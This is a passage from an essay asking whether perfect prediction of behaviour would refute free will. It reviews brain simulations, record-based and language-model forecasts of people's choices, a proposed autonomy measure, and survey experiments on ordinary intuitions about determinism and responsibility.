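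The worm's movements may be hard to forecast anyway. In 2021, Tosif Ahamed, Antonio Costa and Greg Stephens analysed videos of crawling worms and found signs of deterministic chaos. The worms mostly repeated a few patterns, such as crawling forwards, reversing and turning, but small differences in posture grew over time.

In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has nearly 140,000 nerve cells and more than 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to simulate the whole brain with very simple model cells that all worked the same way. When they switched on the simulated cells that taste sugar, the activity spread to the cells that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Tests on living flies confirmed most of their predictions about which cells take part in feeding. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues simulated much of the fly's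 visual system from its wiring and the assumption that it has to detect motion. Their predictions of how individual cell types respond agreed with 26 earlier studies.

These predictions describe what a typical fly's brain does when someone switches on a known input. They do not cover when a particular fly will land, or whether it will feed when it is both hungry and frightened. Shiu's simulated brain starts with no neurons firing, and it does not include hunger or learning. Predicting what a real fly will do would require knowing the state of its cells at a given moment as well as their connections.

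In 2025, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar simulated pairs of networks that had identical wiring but differed in the properties of their cells. The wiring often did little to determine how a network behaved, but recordings from a small share of the cells were enough to recover much of the activity of the others. Predicting what a brain will do may therefore not require measuring everything in it.

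Researchers made these maps by cutting the brain into thin slices, so nobody can check a forecast of what that fly would have done next. Aaronson's test of predictability rules out destroying the subject, so nobody has yet met it, even for a fly. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, more than 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

### Records and circumstances

Other forecasts use no brain data. The largest organised attempt to predict individual lives from ordinary records was the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. The data covered 4,242 families, with nearly 13,000 items on each, from the child's birth to age nine. The organisers asked research teams to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether it had been evicted, and 160 teams submitted forecasts. Each team saw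 the outcomes for half the families and had to predict outcomes that only the organisers could see.

The organisers scored them with

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true outcome, ŷ the forecast and ȳ the average outcome in the data that the teams had studied. A perfect forecast scores 1, and giving every family the average scores about 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Since √(1 − 0.2) is 0.89, even a score of 0.2 makes the typical error only about 11% smaller than that of someone who predicts the average for everyone.

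The best entries, many of them using modern machine learning, did little better than a simple model with four items chosen by an expert. Three were about the mother at the child's birth, and the fourth was usually the child's own earlier result. The teams tended to make wrong predictions for the same families, so better methods alone would probably not have helped much. Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. Some important events happened after the last survey, and no survey had asked about others. The study also had too few families for a program to learn how so many circumstances combine.

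People's location at a given hour is much easier to predict. In 2010 Chaoming Song and colleagues studied three months of records from 50,000 mobile phone users. They found that, given a person's history, the remaining uncertainty about their location averaged 0.8 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 1.74 equally likely places (2^0.8). They calculated from this that no method could predict location correctly more than about 93% of the time on average. No program had reached this limit, which is high largely because people sleep at home and go to the same workplace.

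Forecasts like these would get much of Anna's ordinary week right. They would do worst on the Friday when she chooses a new job, because her records contain no similar situation.

### Models of human choices

Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. They made it by further training Meta's general language model Llama 3.1 on written records of 160 experiments, in which more than 60,000 participants made over 10 million choices. Centaur estimates the probability of each possible next choice from a description of the experiment and what the participant has done so far.

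Centaur assigned a geometric mean probability of about 64% to the choices made by participants who were not in its training data. Psychologists' specialised models for particular tasks assigned about 57%, and Centaur did better than them in all but one of the experiments compared. The experiments had different numbers of options, so there is no single chance level. Centaur predicts one trial ahead, a matter of seconds, and is given the person's earlier choices in the same task.

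Critics accept the scores but dispute what Centaur has learned. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the description of a task with an order to choose option A. A participant who understood the order would always pick A, but Centaur often kept giving the answers that people had given to the original task. It seems to rely partly on patterns in the answers rather than on the questions. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur generate whole runs of choices, instead of predicting each choice from the real ones before it. Its behaviour then differed systematically from people's. This matters for Anna, because a forecast from Monday to Friday cannot be corrected with what she does on Tuesday.

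Other researchers have built models of particular people. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues arranged two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered surveys as that person. On a standard survey of social attitudes, the models matched the people's answers about 69% of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, so the models did 85% as well as the people. On economic games, in which people decide how to share or invest money, the models did about 66% as well.

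Park's team also ran five experiments on both the people and the models. The same four effects appeared in both groups, and the effect sizes in the two groups had a correlation of 0.98. The models were therefore much better at predicting group averages than at predicting what one person would say.

Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues reported in 2025 on "digital twins" of real people, which they built from each person's answers to hundreds of questions and tested in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's averaged about 0.2, which corresponds to an R² of 0.04. The twins' answers also varied less than people's do.

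All these models predict answers and choices on a screen, where the researcher has listed the options in advance. They also depend on what people have said about themselves rather than physical data, so even a perfect score would not amount to complete prediction of human behaviour.

### A measure of freedom that leaves out prediction

Verschure, a professor at Miguel Hernández University in Elche, Spain, proposes to measure how free an act is without considering how predictable it is. *The six capacities of responsible autonomy* describes six abilities he thinks a free agent needs. RUVID's *Un nuevo método permite medir el libre albedrío de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), a university press release, illustrates them with the example of someone who finds a lost wallet while running to work.

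| Capacity | In the story of the wallet | What Verschure calls an agent without it |
|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Imagining the owner, who is not there, discovering the loss | The empty organism |
| Endogenous drive | Weighing one's own need to be at work on time | The passive transducer |
| Leeway | Thinking of several options, such as finding the owner or going to the police | The Laplacian automaton |
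| Normative self-governance | Working out what others expect, and holding back from keeping the money | The wanton |
| Diachronic integrity | Acting consistently with a lifetime of honesty | The Humean bundle |
| Experiential ownership | Recognising the decision as one's own | The alien agent |

The companion paper, Verschure's *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* (2026), describes a process that would produce such acts. The brain condenses the present situation into a few starting options, expands them into possible courses of action and selects one. It carries out that action only if it passes certain checks, and otherwise looks for alternatives. In this account, an act is free to the degree that the agent's own process produces it in this way, with all six capacities working within their proper limits.

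Verschure gives each capacity a formula. Leeway, for example, is

ℒ = B₀ · Λ(Δ₀), with B₀ = H(p₀)/log N

B₀ measures how evenly the brain's starting weight is spread over the N options it could hold at once. Λ measures how far the brain can develop its starting options. If Anna's brain could hold four options and gave equal weight to two jobs, B₀ would be log 2/log 4, or 0.5. If only the hospital job ever occurred to her, B₀ and her leeway would both be 0.

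Predictability does not count against freedom on this account. None of the six conditions refers to an outside observer, so a card in a drawer that correctly predicted Anna's choice would not change her score. Verschure accepts determinism and holds that the brain generates its alternatives deterministically from the person's own history, so that they are "visited, not sampled". He rejects the idea that freedom consists in producing random options to seem unpredictable. Someone who can think of only one thing to do may be easy to predict, but would score badly because they lack alternatives. Someone whose thinking was too disordered for anyone to predict would also score badly.

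The proposed ESRA tests are meant to measure capacities for autonomy in people, animals and AI systems. An examiner disturbs one part of the process and checks whether the internal quantity changes before the behaviour does. For example, a person's trust in their own plans should fall quickly when a plan fails and recover slowly. The examiner assumes that the system has no autonomy unless there is evidence against this. If nobody can measure the relevant quantity, the verdict is "not identified".

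No person or machine has yet taken the whole set of tests. Verschure's profiles of a typical human and of a patient with addiction are predictions of his theory. He says the theory would be refuted if, for example, a simulated agent with all six capacities did not score as freer than versions with one capacity removed.

It is harder to say whether the score measures free will. Verschure says he is replacing a vague idea with an exact one and deliberately dropping the notion of an uncaused choice. An incompatibilist will answer that Verschure has dropped the part in dispute. Verschure also says the consequence argument is "not defeated but reframed", because the agent's own history of learning makes the difference to an act. But if determinism is true, that history also follows from the remote past.

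Manipulation is also a problem. In the first paper, Verschure dismisses Pereboom's case of Professor Plum, partly because he thinks an agent cannot have the right kind of history if someone else wrote its values. In the second, he admits that an indoctrinated agent could pass his tests, and that engineers install reasons in AI systems every day. Passing the tests would then show that the agent governs itself well by values someone else gave it, which is what troubles Pereboom.

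### The distance to a complete prediction

Suppose Anna makes 400 two-way choices between Monday and Friday, and a program predicts each of them independently with 64% accuracy. The chance that it gets them all right is less than one in 10⁷⁷. For an even chance of getting them all right, it would need about 99.83% accuracy on each choice. The brain studies predict behaviour seconds ahead at most, and usually just one prescribed movement. Forecasts made years ahead cover broad outcomes, and the best of them explain about a fifth of the differences between families.

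The experiments of Libet, Fried and Soon mainly concern when people become aware of their choices. They show that brain activity connected with a choice starts before people report having chosen. This could happen whether or not determinism is true, since chance might affect that activity or anything that came before it. If Soon's program had been right every time, that would have shown that the brain settled on a button several seconds before the press, but not that the remote past had settled the choice. Such a result could still count against some libertarian theories. The timing also matters to compatibilists such as Nahmias, who think free will requires conscious reasoning to help produce our actions.

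The results from the Fragile Families Challenge, Centaur and the digital twins are almost no evidence for or against determinism, because their predictions leave out nearly all the physical facts. When they fail, that is no evidence of free will, just as a wrong weather forecast is no evidence that the weather could have been different. Accurate predictions show that people have habits and reasons, which Hume and Mill thought compatible with freedom.

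The animal studies come closer to testing whether physical facts fix behaviour, because researchers can add data about one brain and see how much the forecasts improve. If forecasts of an animal's choices kept improving towards 100% accuracy as the data became more complete, that would support determinism about its brain. If they stopped improving at 70%, the remaining errors might be due to chance or to facts that nobody had measured. On Bohm's theory, nobody could ever measure some of those facts.

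## Whether ordinary people think complete prediction removes free will

Several scientists are confident that ordinary people would stop believing in free will if they encountered a machine like Anna's. Harris thinks his imagined scanner would dispel the illusion of free will, and Greene and Cohen expect neuroscience to bring about "a rejection of free will as it is ordinarily conceived". Nahmias also quotes the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard, who says that we don't have free will, "Not in the sense we think".

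Whether complete prediction removes free will depends partly on what people mean by "free will", which researchers can test by asking them. In *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis quote Frank Jackson's view that the fundamental issue is whether free action "according to our ordinary conception" exists and is compatible with determinism. If most people see no conflict between free will and determinism, incompatibilists could still be right, but they would have to explain why so many people miss the conflict.

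What people believe about free will may also affect how they behave. In one well-known experiment, people cheated more after reading that free will is an illusion. But a project that tried to repeat 100 psychology findings failed to reproduce this one, and Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) mention the project among their reasons for caution.

### Jeremy Hall and the supercomputer

In 2005 Nahmias, Stephen Morris, Thomas Nadelhoffer and Jason Turner gave undergraduates who had never studied free will a story much like Laplace's. A supercomputer knows all the laws of nature and the current state of everything in the world. On 25 March 2150, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it deduces that he will rob Fidelity Bank at 6 pm on 26 January 2195, and he does. Unlike Anna's forecast, this one cannot use data that reflect Jeremy's own earlier choices, because he has not yet been born.

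Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues (*Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, 2020) report that 76% of the students said Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will. Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono (*Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?*, 2024) report that 83% said he was to blame, and that 88% of those who read that he saved a child said he deserved praise.

Most of the students also said that the story was impossible. The researchers had expected this because some people in a pilot study had rejected the story, saying that Jeremy must have free will. They therefore told everyone to imagine that the computer existed anyway and that Jeremy did not know about the prediction. The pilot answers are awkward for compatibilists, since anyone who thinks that Jeremy's free will makes the computer impossible seems to be an incompatibilist.

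Students might also have thought that a computer could predict what Jeremy did without anything determining it. To check this, the researchers wrote another story, about identical twins adopted by different families. Genes and upbringing completely cause one twin, Fred, to value money above all else and the other, Barney, to value honesty. Smaller majorities this time said that Fred deserved blame for doing wrong (60%) and that Barney deserved praise for doing right (64%).

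### Bill in Universe A

In 2007 Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described two universes. In Universe A, past events completely cause everything that happens, so when John decides to have French fries, his decision "had to happen". Universe B is the same except that human decisions do not have to happen as they do. Nine in ten participants said our universe is more like B.

The researchers asked some participants whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, and about 85% said no. They told others about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of this group, 72% said he was fully responsible. The two majority answers cannot both be right, although no participant contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions.

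Nichols and Knobe suspected that anger at Bill was distorting the second answer. In a further experiment, 64% of participants held a man in a deterministic universe responsible for a sexual assault, but only 23% held one responsible for cheating on his taxes. Later evidence counts against emotion as the main explanation. People with a form of dementia that dulls emotional reactions still tended to hold people like Bill responsible, and emotion made little difference in a combined analysis of 30 studies.

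Nahmias thinks the mistake lies in the answers to the abstract question. He thinks people take determinism to mean that our thoughts and wishes have no effect on what we do, which he calls bypassing. Compatibilists agree that bypassing would remove free will, but determinism does not imply bypassing. He and Dylan Murray found that participants who denied responsibility in Universe A were much more likely to agree with statements such as "a person's decisions have no effect on what they end up doing". When Murray and Nahmias rewrote the abstract stories to make clear that decisions do have effects, fewer people inferred bypassing and attributions of free will rose. Inarimori and colleagues judge that bypassing explains some of the incompatibilist answers, though researchers dispute how many.

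The difference between abstract and concrete questions also appears outside the United States. Majorities in the United States (75%), India (72%), Colombia (68%) and Hong Kong (63%) said that nobody in Universe A could be fully responsible. In a separate study, participants in 20 countries who read about a man like Bill generally blamed him and thought he should be punished.

### Jill and the scanner

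The studies closest to Harris's claim are in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (2014), by Nahmias, Jason Shepard and Shane Reuter. In their story, a woman named Jill agrees to wear a lightweight brain-scanning cap for a month. Neuroscientists use it to predict every decision she makes with 100% accuracy before she is aware of making it, including her votes for President and Governor. Sometimes she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, and they predict that too. The scientists cannot change her brain activity.

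Nahmias and Thompson give detailed results from students at Georgia State University. Of 147 who took the survey, 122 passed checks on whether they had read it properly. These are the shares who agreed with each statement:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Jill voted for Governor of her own free will | 91% |
| Jill was responsible for how she voted for Governor | 90% |
| During the experiment, what Jill did was "up to her" | 87% |
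| If this technology existed, people would not have free will | 12% |
| If this technology existed, people would not be morally responsible | 19% |

Another 166 participants read a version in which the scientists could also alter Jill's brain activity without her knowledge, and once did so to change her vote. Of these, 80% said she lacked free will in that vote, and 74% said she was not responsible for it. Participants therefore did not call Jill free regardless of what happened to her, and they seem to share Pereboom's judgement that a person is not responsible for a choice that neuroscientists produce in him.

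The same participants also judged the vote that the scientists could have interfered with but left alone, rather as Black stood ready to interfere with Jones in Frankfurt's example. For this vote, 74% said that Jill was free and 83% that she was responsible, compared with 91% and 90% when nobody could interfere.

The 2014 paper reports two more experiments. One stressed that mental activity is nothing more than brain activity, and the other replaced the scanner with mind-readers. The results were similar, so people's judgments seem to depend little on whether the predictions are based on neurons or souls. In a separate survey of 330 people, chosen to be representative of Americans, 82% agreed that each person has a non-physical essence, but only 30% agreed that people without immaterial souls would lack free will.

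Nahmias and Thompson think most participants assumed the scanner was detecting Jill's reasons. Only 21% agreed that her reasons had no effect on what she did, and people who agreed with such statements were more likely to deny that she was free.

If these answers reflect what people think, Harris was wrong about ordinary opinion. The answers are weaker evidence that ordinary people are compatibilists about determinism, because the scientists predict Jill's behaviour from her own recent brain activity, as Anna's machine does, and the story does not mention the remote past, on which the consequence argument depends. Nahmias and Thompson acknowledge that the story does not explicitly describe determinism.

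### What people thought Jill could still do

Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2015), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, suspected that people were calling Jill free because they had not really accepted that the prediction was perfect. They got the idea from an earlier study of religious belief, in which people who agreed that God can do two things at once still misremembered a story as saying that God answered one prayer and then another. These people had filled in the story with what they know about human beings.

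Rose and colleagues thought people might similarly fill in Jill's story with their belief that human choices are undetermined. They distinguished "importing", which adds something the story leaves open, from "intruding", which adds something that contradicts the story.

Rose and colleagues ran six online experiments, with 536 Americans in the final analyses. In the first, 94% of those who read about the scanner said Jill voted freely, much as in the original study. Everyone who read that the scientists had manipulated her vote said she had not voted freely. The researchers also asked what Jill could have done once the brain activity that led to her vote had occurred. In the third experiment, they asked similar questions about a simpler choice, whether to press a button with the left or the right hand. The table shows the percentage who answered "yes", counting only people who called Jill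 free in the prediction story or unfree in the manipulation story.

| Could Jill have... | Vote, predicted | Vote, manipulated | Button, predicted | Button, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acted differently after the brain activity occurred? | 69% | 12% | 24% | 29% |
| acted differently when she became aware of what she was going to do? | 81% | 26% | 51% | 22% |
| changed her mind at that point? | 84% | 21% | 62% | 28% |

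Rose and colleagues argue that everyone who answered "yes" about Jill, whose behaviour the scientists predict, misread the story. They reason that if the scientists are always right and already have their evidence, Jill could not have done otherwise. They conclude that people were judging a Jill whose future was still open rather than the Jill in the story.

This repeats the mistake in step 3 of the argument from prediction, because it treats forecasts that are never wrong as forecasts that cannot be wrong. A participant might think that Jill could have voted for someone else, and that the scientists would then have seen different brain activity and predicted that vote. Rose and colleagues tested this reply in their fifth experiment, in which 68 people rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with more exact statements, including that someone with exactly the same brain activity as Jill could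 still decide to use the right hand. The average rating for that statement was 5.2 after the prediction story and 3.1 after the manipulation story. This result is better evidence of misreading, because two people with the same brain activity would get the same forecast.

In the sixth experiment, participants imagined that the universe began again from just before Jill's choice, with everything the same. They were asked for the chance that she would now use her other hand, and 69% of those who had read the prediction story gave a figure other than 0% or 100%. The story never says that her choice is determined, so these answers do not contradict it, and Rose and colleagues count them as importing. The answers suggest that many people who call Jill free have an undetermined choice in mind.

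The button results are harder to fit to either side's account. Three quarters of the people who called Jill free said that she could not have used her other hand once the brain activity had occurred, which looks like real compatibilism. Yet 62% said that she could have changed her mind when she became aware of her decision, which in the story happens after the brain activity. At least 38% must therefore have given inconsistent answers. In a 2025 comment on The Experimental Philosophy Blog's *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, Sam Murray wrote that he, Nadelhoffer and Elise Dykhuis had also found people's answers about determinism inconsistent.

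Rose and colleagues go further and say that judging Jill free causes people to misread the story. Their evidence is a statistical analysis of which answers seem to depend on which others. When Nahmias and Murray used a similar analysis to argue that bypassing causes incompatibilist answers, Rose and Nichols objected that such analyses cannot establish which judgement causes which. Rose and Nichols have since used other methods to argue against the bypassing explanation, but their objection also applies to their own result about Jill.

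### The supercomputer again

Nahmias has answered only briefly, in a footnote to his chapter on the brain as the source of free will. He accepts that people may be so committed to a libertarian view that they reject what the story says once they think about a human being making a decision, and he calls for more research. He and Thompson had already given some evidence against this. Of their students, 80% thought that the scanner could exist one day. The others mentioned its cost, the complexity of the brain or the likelihood that governments would forbid it, and none gave free will or the soul as a reason.

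Nadelhoffer, who co-wrote the 2005 study, has since turned against its conclusion. In 2020 he and his colleagues gave 1,296 Americans either the supercomputer story or one about a universe that repeatedly restarts and always unfolds the same way. Some versions were about a person and others about a robot. Of those who read about a particular robbery or rescue that the supercomputer predicted, 77% said the story was impossible.

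The main test was to ask participants how likely Jeremy was to do something different from what the computer predicted. When the story was about a particular action, half the participants put the chance above zero. Among those who answered zero and had read about a person, only 39% said that he was free. Nadelhoffer and colleagues conclude that most apparent compatibilists have not understood that the stories are deterministic.

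The researchers expected compatibilists to reply that "there was a chance" means only that Jeremy would have acted differently if the past had been different. They answer that, in that sense, there is always a chance of everything and a robot could also have done otherwise, yet participants saw less chance of a robot departing from the forecast and were less willing to call it free. This is a fair answer, but I am less sure about the question participants were asked. They answered by moving a slider from 0, labelled "very unlikely", to 100, labelled "very likely", and any answer above 0 counted as a misreading. Someone who chose 2 might have meant "practically none", or might have doubted that any computer is so reliable.

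Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis used clearer wording for Universe A and asked participants whether they agreed with four statements. One was that people's decisions there could have been different even if everything leading up to them had been the same, which contradicts the description of Universe A. According to Inarimori and colleagues, 67% of participants agreed with at least one of the four statements, and those who agreed more strongly were more likely to call people in Universe A responsible.

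A group limited to people who see no chance of a different action may still include some who misunderstood the story. They may have seen no chance because they thought that Jeremy's wishes made no difference, which is the bypassing mistake. Inarimori and colleagues therefore recommend looking at people who neither make this mistake nor read chance into the story. They report that *Do People Understand Determinism?*, by Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer, suggests that reading chance into the stories affects the answers more than bypassing does. Inarimori and colleagues still think it too early to say whether most people are compatibilists, incompatibilists, both or neither.

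Both views nevertheless imply that perfect prediction would not lead most people to stop believing in free will, which matters for Greene and Cohen's forecast. Nahmias thinks most people see no conflict between the two, while Rose and colleagues think people would go on believing in undetermined choices even after accepting that scientists could predict everything. Rose and colleagues compare this to the way trained scientists, when hurried, still accept statements such as "The sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life".

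### What a survey can settle

Surveys like these can show whether people would call Jill free, and careful questions may show why. The answers can test a scientist's claim that prediction refutes free will "as it is ordinarily conceived", but they cannot establish whether Jill is free. If nine people in ten call her free, they could be overlooking a good argument that she isn't, and the validity of the consequence argument does not depend on how many people have thought of it. If most people said she was not free, that would not refute compatibilism either, since they might be wrong about what their own practice of praise and blame requires.

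The biologist Jerry Coyne, who thinks science shows free will to be an illusion, objected to Nahmias's use of the term on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. In *Eddy Nahmias* (2012), he wrote that anyone can define free will so that it fits with determinism, and that by such a definition a computer that gives different outputs for different inputs has free will. Survey respondents are asked to use the words as they already understand them, which answers part of his objection. Coyne could still say that what people call free will is not worth the name.

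People's ordinary idea of free will may also be less definite than either side assumes. Nahmias and Thompson call people "theory-lite", meaning that they are sure they make choices but have no firm view about how choices work. Physicists say solid objects are mostly empty space, but hardly anyone now says solidity is an illusion. If people think of free will in the same way, they would revise their view of how choices work before they stopped believing they make them. *Forget the Folk* (2019) offers a different explanation, that people want to go on holding others responsible and adjust their answers to allow it.

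People with no firm view are easy to influence. Nahmias gave 152 participants an invented news report about scientists who predicted students' course choices from their brain activity with 70% accuracy. One group saw the headline "Neuroscientists Discover that Free Will is an Illusion" with matching comments from a scientist, and 63% said the study was evidence against free will. The other group read about the same study under the headline "Neuroscientists Discover How Free Will Works", also with matching comments. In that group, 16% said the study was evidence against free will and 68% said it was evidence for it.

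All these participants were imagining a machine, and people are poor at predicting their own reactions. In *Emulating Future Neurotechnology Using Magic* (2022), Olson, Cyr and colleagues used stage magic to convince 59 people that a fake scanner could read their attitudes. It gave them random feedback about how they felt towards charity. About 80% gave reasons why the feedback was right, and their stated attitudes moved towards it, though their donations did not change. The researchers did not ask about free will, but the same method could be used to do so. Someone who had opened a drawer every Saturday for a year and found the right name on the card each time might answer differently from a student who had spent a few minutes with a story about Jill.
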